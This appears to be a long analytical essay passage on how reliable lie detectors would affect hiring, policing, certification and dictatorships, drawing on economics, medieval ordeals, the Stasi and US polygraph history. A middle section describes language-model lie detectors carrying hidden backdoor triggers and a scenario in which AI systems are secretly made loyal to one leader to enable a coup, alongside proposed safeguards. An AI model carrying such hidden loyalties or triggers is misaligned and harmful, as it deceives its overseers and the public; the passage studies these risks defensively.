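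Unraveling can also be incomplete even when observers are as suspicious as the theory requires. In *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) had groups of six "workers" decide whether to pay to reveal their productivity. A computer played the employers and paid each silent worker the average productivity of all the silent ones. The theory predicts that five of the six (83.3%) would reveal their productivity, but only slightly more than half did. Benndorf (2018) had people play the employers and again found less disclosure than the theory predicts.

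One explanation is that workers in the middle must predict what several others will do before they can see that staying silent will lower their pay. *Behavioral Forces Driving Information Unraveling* (2022), by the same three economists, tested this by giving workers five minutes to watch each other's choices before making a final decision. About half of the groups then unraveled completely. The others stopped partway, which the economists attributed to a dislike of inequality, since each worker who reveals lowers the pay of those who stay silent.

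In that experiment, the six workers' productivities were 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200 points, and revealing cost 100 points. If all six stayed silent, each received 483. After complete unraveling, the most productive worker had 507, the second had 482, and the least productive had 200. Five of the six were worse off than if nobody had revealed anything, although each had made the choice that paid best at the time.

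These experiments may understate what would happen with a lie detector, because a yes-or-no question doesn't require a long chain of reasoning. But players have no reason to feel ashamed of a secret number or insulted by a request to show it, whereas honest people may refuse a lie detector because they find it degrading. Their refusals would make refusing weaker evidence of dishonesty.

In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied more than a million customers of a large US car insurer between 2012 and 2016. New customers could let a plug-in device monitor their driving for up to six months in return for a chance of lower premiums. As the theory predicts, safer drivers were more likely to agree. They also drove more safely while the device was in the car, and their average risk fell by 30%. But take-up was low, and premiums for drivers who refused did not keep rising.

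Jin and Vasserman give two main reasons. They estimate that the average driver disliked monitoring as much as losing $93, which meant many refused for reasons unrelated to how they drove. The insurer also could not charge those who refused much more, because they could buy a cheap policy elsewhere. That protection would be weaker for a nurse in a town with one hospital, and a citizen who refuses a test by the tax office has no other tax office to use.

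In 2014 the economist George Akerlof predicted that people without a monitor might eventually be unable to get car insurance. A survey by the loan marketplace LendingTree found that 26% of US drivers were enrolled in a monitoring programme, so most have not had to accept monitoring so far. But 66% would be comfortable sharing their data for a lower premium, so monitoring could still spread as Akerlof feared.

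People who refuse on principle can also slow unraveling. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants to US colleges that did not require scores from the SAT, a standard admissions test. The highest scorers submitted their scores, but women and African Americans often withheld even reasonably good ones. The researchers suspected they did so because they shared a belief that the test was unfair.

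A boycott of lie detectors could protect people in the same way if enough honest people joined. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants are thieves. If only the thieves refuse a test, a refusal proves guilt. If 9 of the 90 honest applicants also refuse, 53% of refusers are thieves, and if 45 refuse, the share falls to 18%. But each honest person who joins risks missing out on a job to protect others, and Peppet doubts that such norms can survive where the information is worth a lot of money.

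### Rules that could stop it

Lawmakers could forbid employers to ask for a test, as the US does with most workplace polygraphs. The ban would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to find out what employers say in private interviews. Even perfect enforcement might not be enough. US law forbids employers to ask applicants about disabilities, and some states forbid questions about religion or politics, but Peppet points out that applicants with favourable answers can volunteer them, which starts the unraveling again. Ana could likewise bring a certificate to her interview without being asked.

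A stronger rule would forbid examinees to show their results. US law bars banks from publishing their inspection reports, because if healthy banks did, customers would flee the others. Peppet thinks a broad ban on people disclosing facts about themselves would violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. People denied the results may also use other information instead. For example, some colleges promise to ignore applicants' finances, but they can favour those who apply early, who are less likely to need financial aid.

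The law could let people say how they did on a lie detection test but keep them from proving it. Only licensed operators would run the machines, and they would give examinees nothing that others could verify. Ana could still say that she had passed, but Ed could say the same. The secret ballot similarly makes votes harder to sell, because voters cannot prove how they voted. This rule would fail as soon as employers had their own machines, because Ana could repeat her claim in front of one. It would also prevent a falsely suspected person from using a test to clear her name.

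Another approach is to keep observers from knowing who refused. Peppet mentions a proposal for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that even they could not open. The public could infer nothing from a president's failure to hand over such a diary. But nobody can encrypt a memory, so a questioner with a lie detector could ask the president what he remembers writing.

A lottery might work better. Suppose an official testing centre turns away half of all volunteers at random, tests the rest, and gives certificates to those who pass. If all 90 honest applicants in the earlier example volunteer, about 45 get certificates. The other 45 are mixed in with the 10 thieves, so only 18% of people without a certificate are thieves, just as if half of the honest applicants had joined a boycott. The centre would have to keep everything except the certificates secret and allow each person only one draw.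 Employers would also have to be barred from using other lie detectors, since they could use one to find out whether an applicant had entered the lottery.

Peppet prefers rules that forbid decision-makers to use the information, however they got it. For example, a 2008 US law bars health insurers from using genetic information against customers. A similar law on lie detection would require employers to ignore both passed tests and refusals, much as some juries must ignore a defendant's silence. Employers could easily invent another reason for rejecting someone, so regulators would need to compare hiring rates for similar applicants who did and did not take a test. Regulators could also use a lie detector on the hiring manager, but he would pass if he did not realize that a refusal had influenced him.

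Such laws are hard to enact. Congress considered the genetic law for more than a decade. Peppet expects the people who benefit from disclosure to oppose restrictions, and they are likely to be richer and better educated than average. In the example, Ana and Ben would lose £3,000 a year between them if a ban restored equal pay. Dev and Ed would gain that money, but they would make poor advocates for the ban because they are thieves. Legislators have sometimes acted before such interests formed. Several US states, for example, barred employers from requiring implanted identity chips before employers had a chance to try them. A ban on using lie detector results would probably be easier to pass before people like Ana have certificates to show.

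## Who builds, runs and certifies the machine

All of these rules depend on the people who run the machines. A clerk at the testing centre that gives out certificates by lottery could sell one to a thief, or report that an honest applicant had failed. The applicant could protest that she had answered honestly, but so could a thief who had failed. An operator therefore has power over examinees even when someone else chooses the questions.

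This power grows as the machine improves. Suppose a ministry tests 10,000 officials and 100 of them lie. A machine that is right 75% of the time flags 75 liars and 2,475 honest officials. If the operator falsely adds one of the minister's rivals to the list of those flagged, the rival can point out that 97% of them are honest. A machine that is right 99.9% of the time flags about 100 liars and 10 honest officials, so the rival's colleagues would think there was a 91% chance that he had lied. The operator could add ten rivals, and the total of 120 would look as if a few more officials had lied that year.

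### Priests and hot iron

From the ninth century to the thirteenth, European courts settled difficult cases by ordeal, a test that many people believed could not fail. The accused carried a red-hot iron for nine feet or took a stone out of boiling water, and a priest bandaged the hand. If the hand was clean three days later, people took this as God's verdict of innocence. In another version, the accused was lowered into a pool on a rope, and sinking meant innocence. Judges decided who had to undergo an ordeal and on what charge, but priests ran it.

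In *Ordeals*, the economist Peter Leeson (2012) argues that priests usually decided the result of an ordeal. Under one tenth-century English law, only the priest and the accused could be in the church while the iron heated. Two men from each side then came in to check that it was hot, but the spectators had to stand along the walls. The iron lay on dying coals until the last prayer, and the priest sprinkled the accused's hand with holy water before the accused picked it up. Three days later, the priest judged whether the hand was "clean or foul", and no law defined either word.

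Leeson thinks priests used this freedom to reach correct verdicts. Guilty people who believed in the ordeal expected God to expose them, so they confessed, settled or fled. Only innocent people went through with it, and a priest who understood this could let the iron cool.

The scheme is harder to sustain if people doubt that God decides the result. Suppose the accused loses 10 units if he fails an ordeal and 4 if he settles beforehand, and he thinks there is a 30% chance that God decides the result and a 70% chance that the priest does. If priests fail nobody, a guilty man expects to lose only 3 units by taking the ordeal, so he takes it. If priests fail a share *g* of the people who take it, he expects to lose 3 + 7*g*, which is more than 4 once *g* exceeds one in seven. An innocent man expects to lose 7*g*, so he still takes the ordeal as long as *g* is below four in seven. To keep the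 guilty away, priests must therefore fail slightly more than one in seven of the people who take the ordeal, all of whom are innocent in Leeson's model. An operator whose test works because people fear it can therefore have a reason to produce false positives on purpose.

As Leeson points out, these victims' complaints would do little damage to the ordeal's reputation, because a guilty person would also call it a sham. Outside evidence was a greater threat, as when a court hanged a man for murder a few weeks before his supposed victim came home.

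The best records come from Várad in Hungary (now Oradea, Romania), where clergy kept a register of hot-iron ordeals from 1208 to 1235. Of 308 cases, 100 ended early, mostly because the parties settled. In the other 208, the accused passed 130 times, or 62.5%. Leeson also cites 19 results from English royal courts between 1194 and 1219, of which 17 were passes. Only three of the English ordeals used hot iron, though. The other 16 used cold water, where the accused passed by sinking, and a lean man has about an 80% chance of sinking even if the priest does nothing to help him.

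Red-hot iron should burn almost anyone, so the Várad figures are good evidence that priests cooled the iron or were lenient when they inspected hands. The figures do not show that the priests' verdicts were right, because nobody separately recorded who was guilty.

Historians have doubted the rest of Leeson's theory. In History News Network's *Just one long ordeal?* (2010), a medievalist objected that the theory requires very credulous ordinary people and cynical priests. Leeson replies in part that priests may have sincerely seen themselves as God's instruments. The medievalist also asked why guilty believers would let a case reach an ordeal, and noted that litigants often proposed one as a bargaining tactic and then avoided it, because they knew that someone could rig the result and that friendly judges were better than hostile ones. Both sides accept that priests had discretion, but they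 disagree about whether priests used it to find the truth.

One of the medievalist's examples shows how an interested party could use that discretion. In 988 the monastery of Sant Cugat, near Barcelona, accused Sentemir of having his wife burn a will that left the monastery a generous bequest. The monastery's abbot was one of the three men presiding over the court. Sentemir offered to undergo the hot-water ordeal, burned his hand, and then confessed.

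Other Iberian courts took more care. A chapter in Barrett and Wilkinson's *Lincoln Readings of Texts, Materials, and Contexts* (2024) describes a dispute over a monastery's land in 953. A neutral third party put his hand into the cauldron while a supporter of each side held it, so neither side had to trust the other's account of what happened.

The church eventually ended trial by ordeal. Peter the Chanter, a Paris theologian who died in 1197, collected stories of its failures. Baldwin (1961) retells them in *The Intellectual Preparation for the Canon of 1215 against Ordeals*. In one, a father had to defend his inheritance by having a son undergo the cold-water ordeal, so he tested all his sons beforehand and found one who was certain to pass. In another, three men had to carry the same hot iron in turn, which gave the last man the best chance.

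In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a meeting of bishops under Pope Innocent III, forbade priests to bless ordeals. It did not forbid secular courts to use them, as Baldwin points out, but without priests the ordeal lost its authority. Denmark abolished it in 1216 and England in 1219, but it lasted longer in places such as Hungary and Poland, where priests ignored the ban. Courts were already moving towards witnesses, documents and juries, which also contributed to the ordeal's decline. The council condemned trial by combat too, but this needed no priest and survived in England until 1456.

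The priests' refusal mattered because no one could replace them. Before 1215 some secular officials even fined priests who refused to take part. The owner of an automatic lie detector would depend much less on anyone's conscience, because a machine that needs no skilled operator would keep working if the person running it resigned.

### Who pays the examiner

Many modern examiners are paid by the people they examine. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher.

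The researchers tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for it, according to 3ie, an organization that evaluates development programmes, and the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random. A common fund paid these auditors a fixed fee that was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent technicians revisited a random sample of plants to check the readings, and in the second year auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

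The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a friendly report. The experiment cannot show how much random assignment, the common fund, the repeat visits and the bonus each contributed, because the same plants got all four. A government that copied only the cheapest part might therefore get much less of the benefit.

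Lie detection would create similar incentives. Job applicants who wanted a certificate would look for a lenient operator, as the plants did. A police force that hired its own operators might prefer ones who flagged many suspects, since a failed test can help produce a confession. Paying operators from a common fund would weaken both incentives. Repeat visits would be harder to copy, because a technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions but not what a suspect believed at the time of an earlier test.

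Random assignment also doesn't correct a fault in a machine that every operator uses. In *State v. Chun*, which New Jersey's Supreme Court decided in 2008, defendants challenged the Alcotest, a machine that police used to measure alcohol on drivers' breath. They won the right to have its source code, the program that turns measurements into a result, examined. Experts found an error that could produce a wrong reading in some cases where the driver had to give a third breath sample. The court held that the machine was generally reliable but ordered a correction. Police could keep using the test, and drivers were protected from a fault that their own testimony could not have revealed.

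### A machine with favourites

Reading the code would reveal much less about a lie detector built on a language model, because most of what it does depends on billions of numbers that a computer, not a programmer, sets during training. The researcher Carl Shulman, discussing trust in AI systems generally, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that even Russian or Chinese security agencies could not find every hidden flaw in a product as large as Windows. Developers can also train an AI model to behave normally until it meets a special trigger, then do something quite different.

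For a lie detector, the trigger could be a face, a voice or an odd phrase that insiders know to include in their answers. The inventor in Halperin's novel used a similar trigger to hide his own lies. An ordinary accuracy trial would almost certainly miss such a trigger. If a machine ignores the lies of 20 people in a country of 50 million, a trial with 3,000 randomly chosen citizens has about a 1 in 800 chance of including any of them.

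Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use hidden loyalties of this kind to seize a state. It considers AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Such systems could replace the soldiers and officials whom even dictators now need, and who can refuse to help. The head of an AI company could secretly order its AI workers to make the next generation of systems loyal to him. Those systems could build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which could eventually control military robots. A leader could also keep the most capable systems for himself, so that nobody else could detect or resist what he was doing.

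A rigged lie detector would help someone planning a coup, because its results determine whom other people trust. It could pass his accomplices when they apply to join the security service and flag the officers most likely to resist him, whose dismissals would then look like good security. Rigging it this way would take much less advanced AI than the rest of Forethought's scenario, since a list of people to pass or flag might be enough. Exclusive access would help him even if the detector weren't rigged. A president with the only reliable detector could question every general about plots without having to face the same test.

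Forethought recommends that auditors inspect AI models, their training data and the code used to train them. It also recommends securing models against executives at the companies that build them, and having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power. Audits, for example, would not protect people from a president who could cancel them.

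### Rival machines

Shulman proposes solving the problem of trust by letting rivals check each other. If political parties or countries each build an honest AI system, or have people they trust inspect one, the systems should give the same answers to factual questions. He compares this to scientists of different religions, who agree on when the dinosaurs lived. If one side rigged its system, the others could tell because its answers would differ from theirs. He was talking about AI advisers, but the same method could work for lie detectors if they all analysed the same recording of an examinee.

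Much depends on what happens when the machines disagree. Imagine that the governing party, the opposition and the courts each have one, and that each machine is 99.9% accurate unless its maker has rigged it. The last column of this table gives the false positives from honest machines whose errors are independent:

| Rule for reporting a lie | Could one maker get an honest person flagged? | Could one maker get a liar passed? | False positives per million honest answers |
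|---|---|---|---|
| One machine flags it | Yes | Yes | 1,000 |
| Either of two machines flags it | Yes | No | 2,000 |
| Both of two machines flag it | No | Yes | 1 |
| At least two of three machines flag it | No | No | 3 |

With two machines, the parties must choose whether to let each side frame its enemies or protect its friends. A majority vote among three machines prevents both, unless two of the makers collude, which they might well do. The governing party and the opposition could both gain from machines biased in politicians' favor, so at least one maker should be someone who does not run for office.

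The low numbers in the table also depend on the detectors making their errors independently. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed combining AI judges from developers who use different designs and training data, so that many of the judges' biases would cancel out, but warned that errors common to all the judges would remain. If three lie detectors shared all their errors, a majority vote would still flag 1,000 honest answers per million. Shared errors are a real risk if the detectors' makers start from the same language model or train on the same few collections of lies, and collecting separate data would be expensive.

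All three machines would also be wrong together if someone altered the recording before they received it. The Iberian courts' solution would work here too. A representative of each side could attend the test and take away a copy of the recording.

Shulman concedes that his method works best once the technology is mature and many groups can build it. Early on, one company or country may be far ahead and may refuse to hand over its system because it provides bargaining power. The first reliable lie detector would probably have no rival to check it against. Courts and employers could refuse to act on its results until at least two other groups had built their own, though this would delay the use of a machine that might clear innocent people.

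Most citizens could not check the machines themselves, so they would have to rely on someone they trust who had checked them. For this reason, Shulman wants people from different political factions to help build and audit AI systems. He notes that US election supervisors include representatives of both parties for the same reason.

Independent lie detectors could also help expose a rigged one. An investigator could use the opposition's machine to test the governing party's engineers on whether they had added hidden exceptions. If AI systems had written the program, the engineers might honestly say no, so the investigator would also have to question whoever instructed those systems.

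A body that certifies lie detectors could fall under political control. Evans and colleagues considered this danger for institutions that would judge whether AI systems' statements are true. A government might appoint sympathetic judges, and later judgements might rely on theirs as precedents. The institution might also use AI systems that it had approved, so an early bias could last for a long time. The same problem would arise with lie detectors if each new machine were trained on statements labelled by the previous one, because it would learn the previous one's errors.

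Evans and colleagues suggest that judgements should rest on outside evidence rather than precedent, and that having several institutions might make it harder for one group to control them all. But they add that having more institutions raises the risk of someone capturing at least one. If each of three institutions has an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 27%, but the chance that a majority are is only about 3%. Three certifiers are therefore safer than one if a machine needs approval from two of them, but more dangerous if the maker can choose which to use, because one corrupt certifier is then enough.

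### Checks that would catch a dishonest operator

The most direct way to check operators is a blind test with known answers. An independent inspectorate would send people to be tested among the ordinary examinees, and would tell some of them to lie about facts it had already confirmed. Operators would not know which examinees the inspectorate had sent. Suppose it sends each operator 100 honest visitors and suspends any operator who flags two or more of them. It would catch about 96% of operators who falsely flag one honest person in 20, and would wrongly suspend only about 1 in 200 of those who properly run a machine that is 99.9% accurate.

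Such visits would not catch an operator who cheats only for or against particular people, so ministers, generals and their best-known opponents would need to take blind tests too. An inspector could show a minister a number and ask her to misreport it, to see whether the machine flags the lie. If it did, that would be weak evidence that the operator is honest, because a lie about a number has no consequences and a careful operator could rig the machine to miss only her lies about money.

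The inspectorate should also assign operators at random, just before each test, and pay them from a common fund. A minister who has bribed one of 50 operators would then have only a 2% chance of getting that operator for a given test. Operators should use machines from different makers, so that random assignment protects examinees from rigged machines as well as corrupt operators.

Someone who fails the test needs access to the evidence: the full recording, the exact questions, the threshold, the software version and the machine's maintenance record. She should be able to have a rival's machine analyse the recording at public expense, since otherwise only rich people could challenge a result. Her experts should be able to test the machine, for example by changing the name or accent in a recording to see whether the verdict changes. Such access conflicts with the need to stop liars from practising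 on a copy of the machine. A court could reduce the risk by letting experts work under a secrecy order and keeping the machine away from the examinee.

The inspectorate should publish how often each machine and operator flags honest people and misses lies, broken down by group of examinees and kind of question. People who know these figures are less likely to be misled by a bad machine, as the game-show experiment suggested. The figures should come from the blind tests, not from the operators' own records, which don't reliably show who lied. When an operator fails, the inspectorate should reopen every case he has handled since he last passed. Agencies that rely on the results would then have reason to want frequent inspections.

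## Governments that test their own citizens and officials

Independent operators and rival machines would protect a general from a false result, but they would not help him if the president asked "Would you like to see me replaced?" and the machine correctly showed that he would. A government that can ask its own people this question learns who secretly opposes it, which dictators have always struggled to find out.

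### Hidden opponents

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real political opinion because it is dangerous to express. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) and an earlier article on the revolutions of 1989, he argued that preference falsification makes governments look much more popular than they are. Critics keep quiet because they think they are alone, and their silence makes other critics feel alone too. Shortly after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans in a survey Kuran cites said the revolution had completely surprised them.

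In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe pointed out that the more people fear a dictator, the more reason they have to feign support, and the harder it is for him to know how many really support him. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. A dictator can try to buy loyalty by overpaying his generals and officials, but he still can't tell whether he has succeeded.

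Kuran explained sudden revolts with an example of ten people. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be protesting before he or she will join. Suppose the ten are army commanders deciding whether to defy a president. The first two rows of this table use Kuran's numbers, and the last two add a loyalty test:

| Situation | Thresholds of the ten commanders | Commanders who defy the president |
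|---|---|---|
| At first | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| One commander becomes slightly bolder | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| The president then replaces the commander whose threshold is 3 with a loyalist | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, never | 3 |
| He replaces the commander whose threshold is 0 instead | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, never | 0 |

At first, one commander defies the president and nobody follows, because the next boldest commanders will join only after two others have rebelled. When one of them becomes willing to follow a single rebel, each new rebel brings in another until nine have joined. Hardly anyone's opinion has changed, so neither the president nor the commanders would have seen the revolt coming. The president can stop it or keep it small by replacing one person, and a loyalty test could tell him whom to replace before anyone has acted.

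Loyalty tests also need less accuracy than a hunt for spies, because secret dislike of a ruler may be common. If three officials in ten secretly oppose the president, 56% of the officials flagged by a machine that is right 75% of the time would be opponents. With a reliable machine, the figure would be more than 99%. In a hunt for one spy among 10,000 employees, even the reliable machine would mostly flag innocent people.

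A president who finds that three in ten of his officials oppose him cannot easily dismiss them all, and he would have to keep the result secret. If those officials learned of it, they would know that many of their colleagues also oppose him, which is how the revolts Kuran describes begin. The people who run the machine would see the result, so the president would have to test them first.

### Why generals and officials matter most

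Dictators have more reason to fear members of their own regime than popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed about one in ten.

Decker argues in *no we should not develop telepathy* that protests bring down a government only when its security forces are unwilling to shoot. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting but did not fire, and the country's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later. Decker concludes that a ruler with a mind-reading machine would have to monitor only the security forces, not the public.

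Testing so few people would require only a small staff. If 500 people could remove a president, and each took a half-hour test every week, seven full-time operators could test them all. If each person answered one question a week and the errors were independent, a machine with a specificity of 99.9% would flag about 26 honest answers a year. A president who dismissed everyone flagged would lose about 5% of his loyal insiders every year. That would do serious damage, but dictators have done far worse on weaker evidence. In the late 1930s, Stalin's secret police killed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals.

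Rulers guard against coups partly by setting up several armed forces that watch each other. They also sometimes appoint mediocre people, whose poor prospects elsewhere give them more reason to stay loyal. The online essay *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* (October 2026) argues that a dictator who could regularly test whether his subordinates were plotting against him could risk hiring competent ones. His government would then be more stable and more capable.

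The same essay gives two reasons why the effect might be smaller. First, soldiers who sincerely say they would shoot at a crowd may find that they can't, so testing them when they are appointed might add little to existing checks. Second, lie detectors could help people plot. A general who wants to remove the president has to worry that the first colleague he approaches will report him. If the two could test each other, they could conspire with much less risk. But the president could ask each of them every week whether anyone had approached him, so lie detectors would help only plotters who could act between tests or avoid them.

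### *Don't Build Mindreading* and the replies to it

The best-known case against giving governments this ability is Keller Scholl's *Don't Build Mindreading*, probably from early August 2026. That July, according to Ynetnews' *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text*, the AI researcher Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI for Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. She described the work as "building telepathy", and Scholl wrote the piece to ask people not to work on it, fund it or sell it their data.

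Keller accepts that telepathy could have benefits, such as letting people prove their honesty to each other. But he thinks the technology would favour "those who rule without consent". People who are happy to work together gain little from catching each other in lies, while a dictator would use every resource of the state to find people as soon as they began to have doubts. A dictatorship can deal with only so many rebels at once, so it would be much safer if it could deal with them one at a time.

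Keller's main historical example is Oskar Schindler, who saved more than 1,000 Jews from the Nazis by lying constantly and spending his fortune on bribes and black-market food. The Nazis investigated Schindler and caught some of the officials he was bribing. Keller argues that if they could also have told when Schindler was lying, he and his workers would have been doomed. The same goes for officials who pretended not to notice the forged papers of people fleeing Yugoslavia.

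A lie detector would have been enough to stop Oskar Schindler, because an inspector could have asked him whether he needed all those workers. It would also have eliminated the ordinary dishonesty among officials that Schindler depended on. A government with perfectly honest officials carries out its orders more reliably, whether those orders are good or murderous.

Keller also imagines officials learning to like their leader enough to pass the morning loyalty test. In an ordinary dictatorship, officials can applaud a leader they despise, but under such a test the safest course would be to persuade themselves that he deserves the applause. Some would probably succeed, so the test could create loyalty as well as measure it.

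Several readers replied that modern dictatorships hardly need such a machine. People who want to overthrow a government have to communicate and organize, and states can already stop that with ordinary surveillance. The October essay similarly argues that China's government is extremely secure against revolts. Anyone organizing a serious revolt there must already avoid cameras and informers, so a lie detector would change little. This argument is a good answer to the fear of mass mind-reading, but a weaker answer to the fear of loyalty tests for insiders, because generals are allowed to talk to each other and cameras can't show what they think of the president.

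A dictator who fears a coup needs to know who is really plotting, and he can't learn that from forced confessions. A reader of Decker's article asked why a dictator would care about the truth when he can already force people to say whatever he wants. That is a fair point about show trials, where the confession only has to sound right.

Other readers thought democracies would use the machine well, by testing candidates for office, exposing corruption and clearing innocent prisoners. One added that a democracy could use it to find officials who wanted a dictatorship. Sceptics answered that people in power would avoid the test by claiming they had secrets to protect, and that existing institutions would write the questions to promote obedience. Leaders already test their staff, and many agencies would need no new law to use the machine, but whether voters could make leaders take the test is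 a separate question.

Democracies also rely on disobedience in emergencies. If a president ordered soldiers to seize ballot boxes, the safest outcome would be for them to refuse. Decker imagines a president who could find out in advance which officials would support him in a coup. The president could legally promote those officials, and elections would continue as usual until he ordered the coup.

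Decker also worries about the general public. According to a figure he cites, British police arrest and question 12,000 people a year over offensive online messages, and he doubts that such a country would resist punishing people for stray thoughts. A lie detector would reveal a passing thought only if someone asked about it. But a question such as "Have you ever felt sympathy for a terrorist group?" would be easy to add to an application form for visas or public jobs, and many harmless people would have to answer yes.

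The replies also raise the question of whether holding back would help. Keller argues that companies speed up a technology for everyone when they train staff, collect data and build up suppliers, and that every year of delay is valuable. The October essay replies that if lie detection is useful to dictatorships, they will almost certainly develop it themselves. Both could be right, because a dictatorship might still develop it but take five years longer. The value of that delay depends on what would happen in the meantime. Some countries might have time to pass laws against loyalty tests, but innocent prisoners would be unable to use the machine to clear their names.

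### Torture becomes more useful

Torture is an unreliable way to get information, because victims say whatever they think will make it stop and torturers often can't tell whether the answers are true. In Friedman's fantasy novel *Salamander*, a prince realizes that truth-telling magic removes this problem. A torturer with a lie detector could continue until the prisoner gave an answer that passed the test. Friedman adds that the public might object less to torture, since the authorities could say that innocent suspects can avoid it by saying they are innocent.

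The machine would let an interrogator get information even from a prisoner who lies. Suppose a prisoner knows which of a million places a rebel is hiding in. The interrogator asks whether the place is in the northern half of the country, then halves the remaining area with each new question. Lying doesn't help the prisoner, because a "no" flagged as a lie is as useful as an honest "yes". Twenty answers are enough, and a machine that is 99.9% accurate has about a 98% chance of judging them all correctly. The prisoner's only defence is to say nothing, so the interrogator has a strong reason to use force to make him speak.

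In principle, a lie detector could also spare prisoners who know nothing, by confirming that they are telling the truth. Torturers cannot now distinguish them from prisoners who refuse to talk. An interrogator might stop when the machine confirmed a prisoner's answer. But he might continue because the machine is wrong once in 1,000 times, or because he suspects the prisoner has trained to beat it, and the prisoner would have no other way to convince him. Nobody knows whether any lie detector would work on a person in pain. If it didn't, the public might accept torture because they trusted meaningless results.

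### What the Stasi could not find out

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how much a government can learn about its people without a lie detector. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and 180,000 informers, together about one person in 60. Officers recruited informers by appealing to their political convictions, offering them favours or threatening to reveal something embarrassing. Most informers signed a pledge, chose a code name and met an officer regularly, often in a borrowed flat. The Stasi used their reports to arrest people, ruin careers, spread rumours and turn friends against each other.

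Some Stasi informers were very close to their targets. Knud Wollenberger reported on his wife Vera, a dissident, but even he could report only what she said and did. In June 1989 the Stasi estimated that East Germany had about 2,500 active opponents, in some 160 groups. Four months later, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig alone.

The Stasi warned party leaders that people were unhappy. But its informers could not identify which of the people still applauding would march once enough others did, because those people had told nobody and may not have known themselves. With a lie detector, officers could have asked them whether they wanted the party to lose power. They could also have tested the informers, who sometimes exaggerated to please their officers or left things out to protect friends.

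The damage done by Stasi informers outlasted the Stasi. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compares neighbouring counties on either side of East German district borders. Each district had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited more heavily than others, so similar counties could have quite different numbers of informers. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less, were less inclined to vote, earned less and were more likely to be unemployed.

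The comparison is convincing because people on either side of a district border shared much the same economy and history. But it measures only the effect of having more informers than a neighbouring district. If the existence of the Stasi made all East Germans less trusting, that would not appear in the results.

Lie detectors might reduce this damage, because a government that can question people directly needs fewer informers. But they could also make trust riskier. An East German dissident could tell a friend a secret fairly safely if she was right that he would never work for the Stasi. If the police could test anyone, her friend could give her away against his will when they asked what he knew. People would then have reason to keep secrets from even their most trusted friends, to protect those friends as well as themselves.

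### American officials and the polygraph

US agencies began testing their own staff soon after the Second World War. Thousands of workers at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee were questioned from 1946, and the CIA began testing in 1948. Examiners asked about communist sympathies, homosexuality and contacts with foreign agents, so the government was looking for people it considered untrustworthy, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

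The polygraph often failed to find spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, passed tests in 1986 and 1991 and was not arrested until 1994. It also misled leak investigators. In 1982 the Pentagon tested people connected with its Defense Resources Board, a group of about 30 senior officials, to find out who had talked to the *Washington Post*. The tests did not find the source, but led investigators to accuse John Tillson, an innocent manager. He cleared his name only because the reporter assured the defence secretary that Tillson was not the source.

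In March 1983 President Reagan signed a directive that let agencies order employees to take a polygraph during a leak investigation and punish those who refused. The questions had to be about the leak. Congress objected, and Reagan suspended the polygraph rule the following year. In late 1985 he approved a wider programme of tests for officials with access to secrets. George Shultz, the secretary of state, said publicly that he would resign the day the government told him it didn't trust him, and the White House quickly backed down.

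Shultz objected that polygraphs accuse innocent people while trained spies can beat them, and he considered the demand for a test an insult. A reliable machine would answer only the first objection. His threat to resign worked because Reagan could not easily do without him, whereas a State Department clerk who made the same threat would have lost his job.

The Pentagon kept expanding its polygraph programmes, and the number of tests more than doubled in the decade before 2011, to over 43,000 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012). Most were for screening applicants and staff. The Energy Department instead stopped screening staff unless it had a specific reason, according to FAS's *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*, though it refused to give up the polygraph entirely. A later report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government,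 concluded that the polygraph is not useful for screening, according to FAS (2021).

Agencies that keep screening people do get confessions from it. When a test shows a "significant response", the examiner asks for an explanation, and FAS reports that many people then volunteer damaging facts about themselves. Defense One's *The Trump administration's lie-detector campaign is more likely to hurt than help* (2025), by a former CIA officer who took about a dozen polygraphs, gives examples such as minor security lapses, undeclared relationships and drug use decades earlier. These confessions do not show that the machine detected a lie, because an examiner could get some of them by pointing to a random mark on the chart if the applicant believed the machine worked.

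The officer also knew of agencies that halted security clearances because applicants reacted strongly to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even though the agencies never found disqualifying behaviour. A reliable detector would help these applicants, because their honest answers would be believed. It would not help an applicant whose honest answer was embarrassing but harmless. At present she can keep quiet and hope the examiner doesn't press her.

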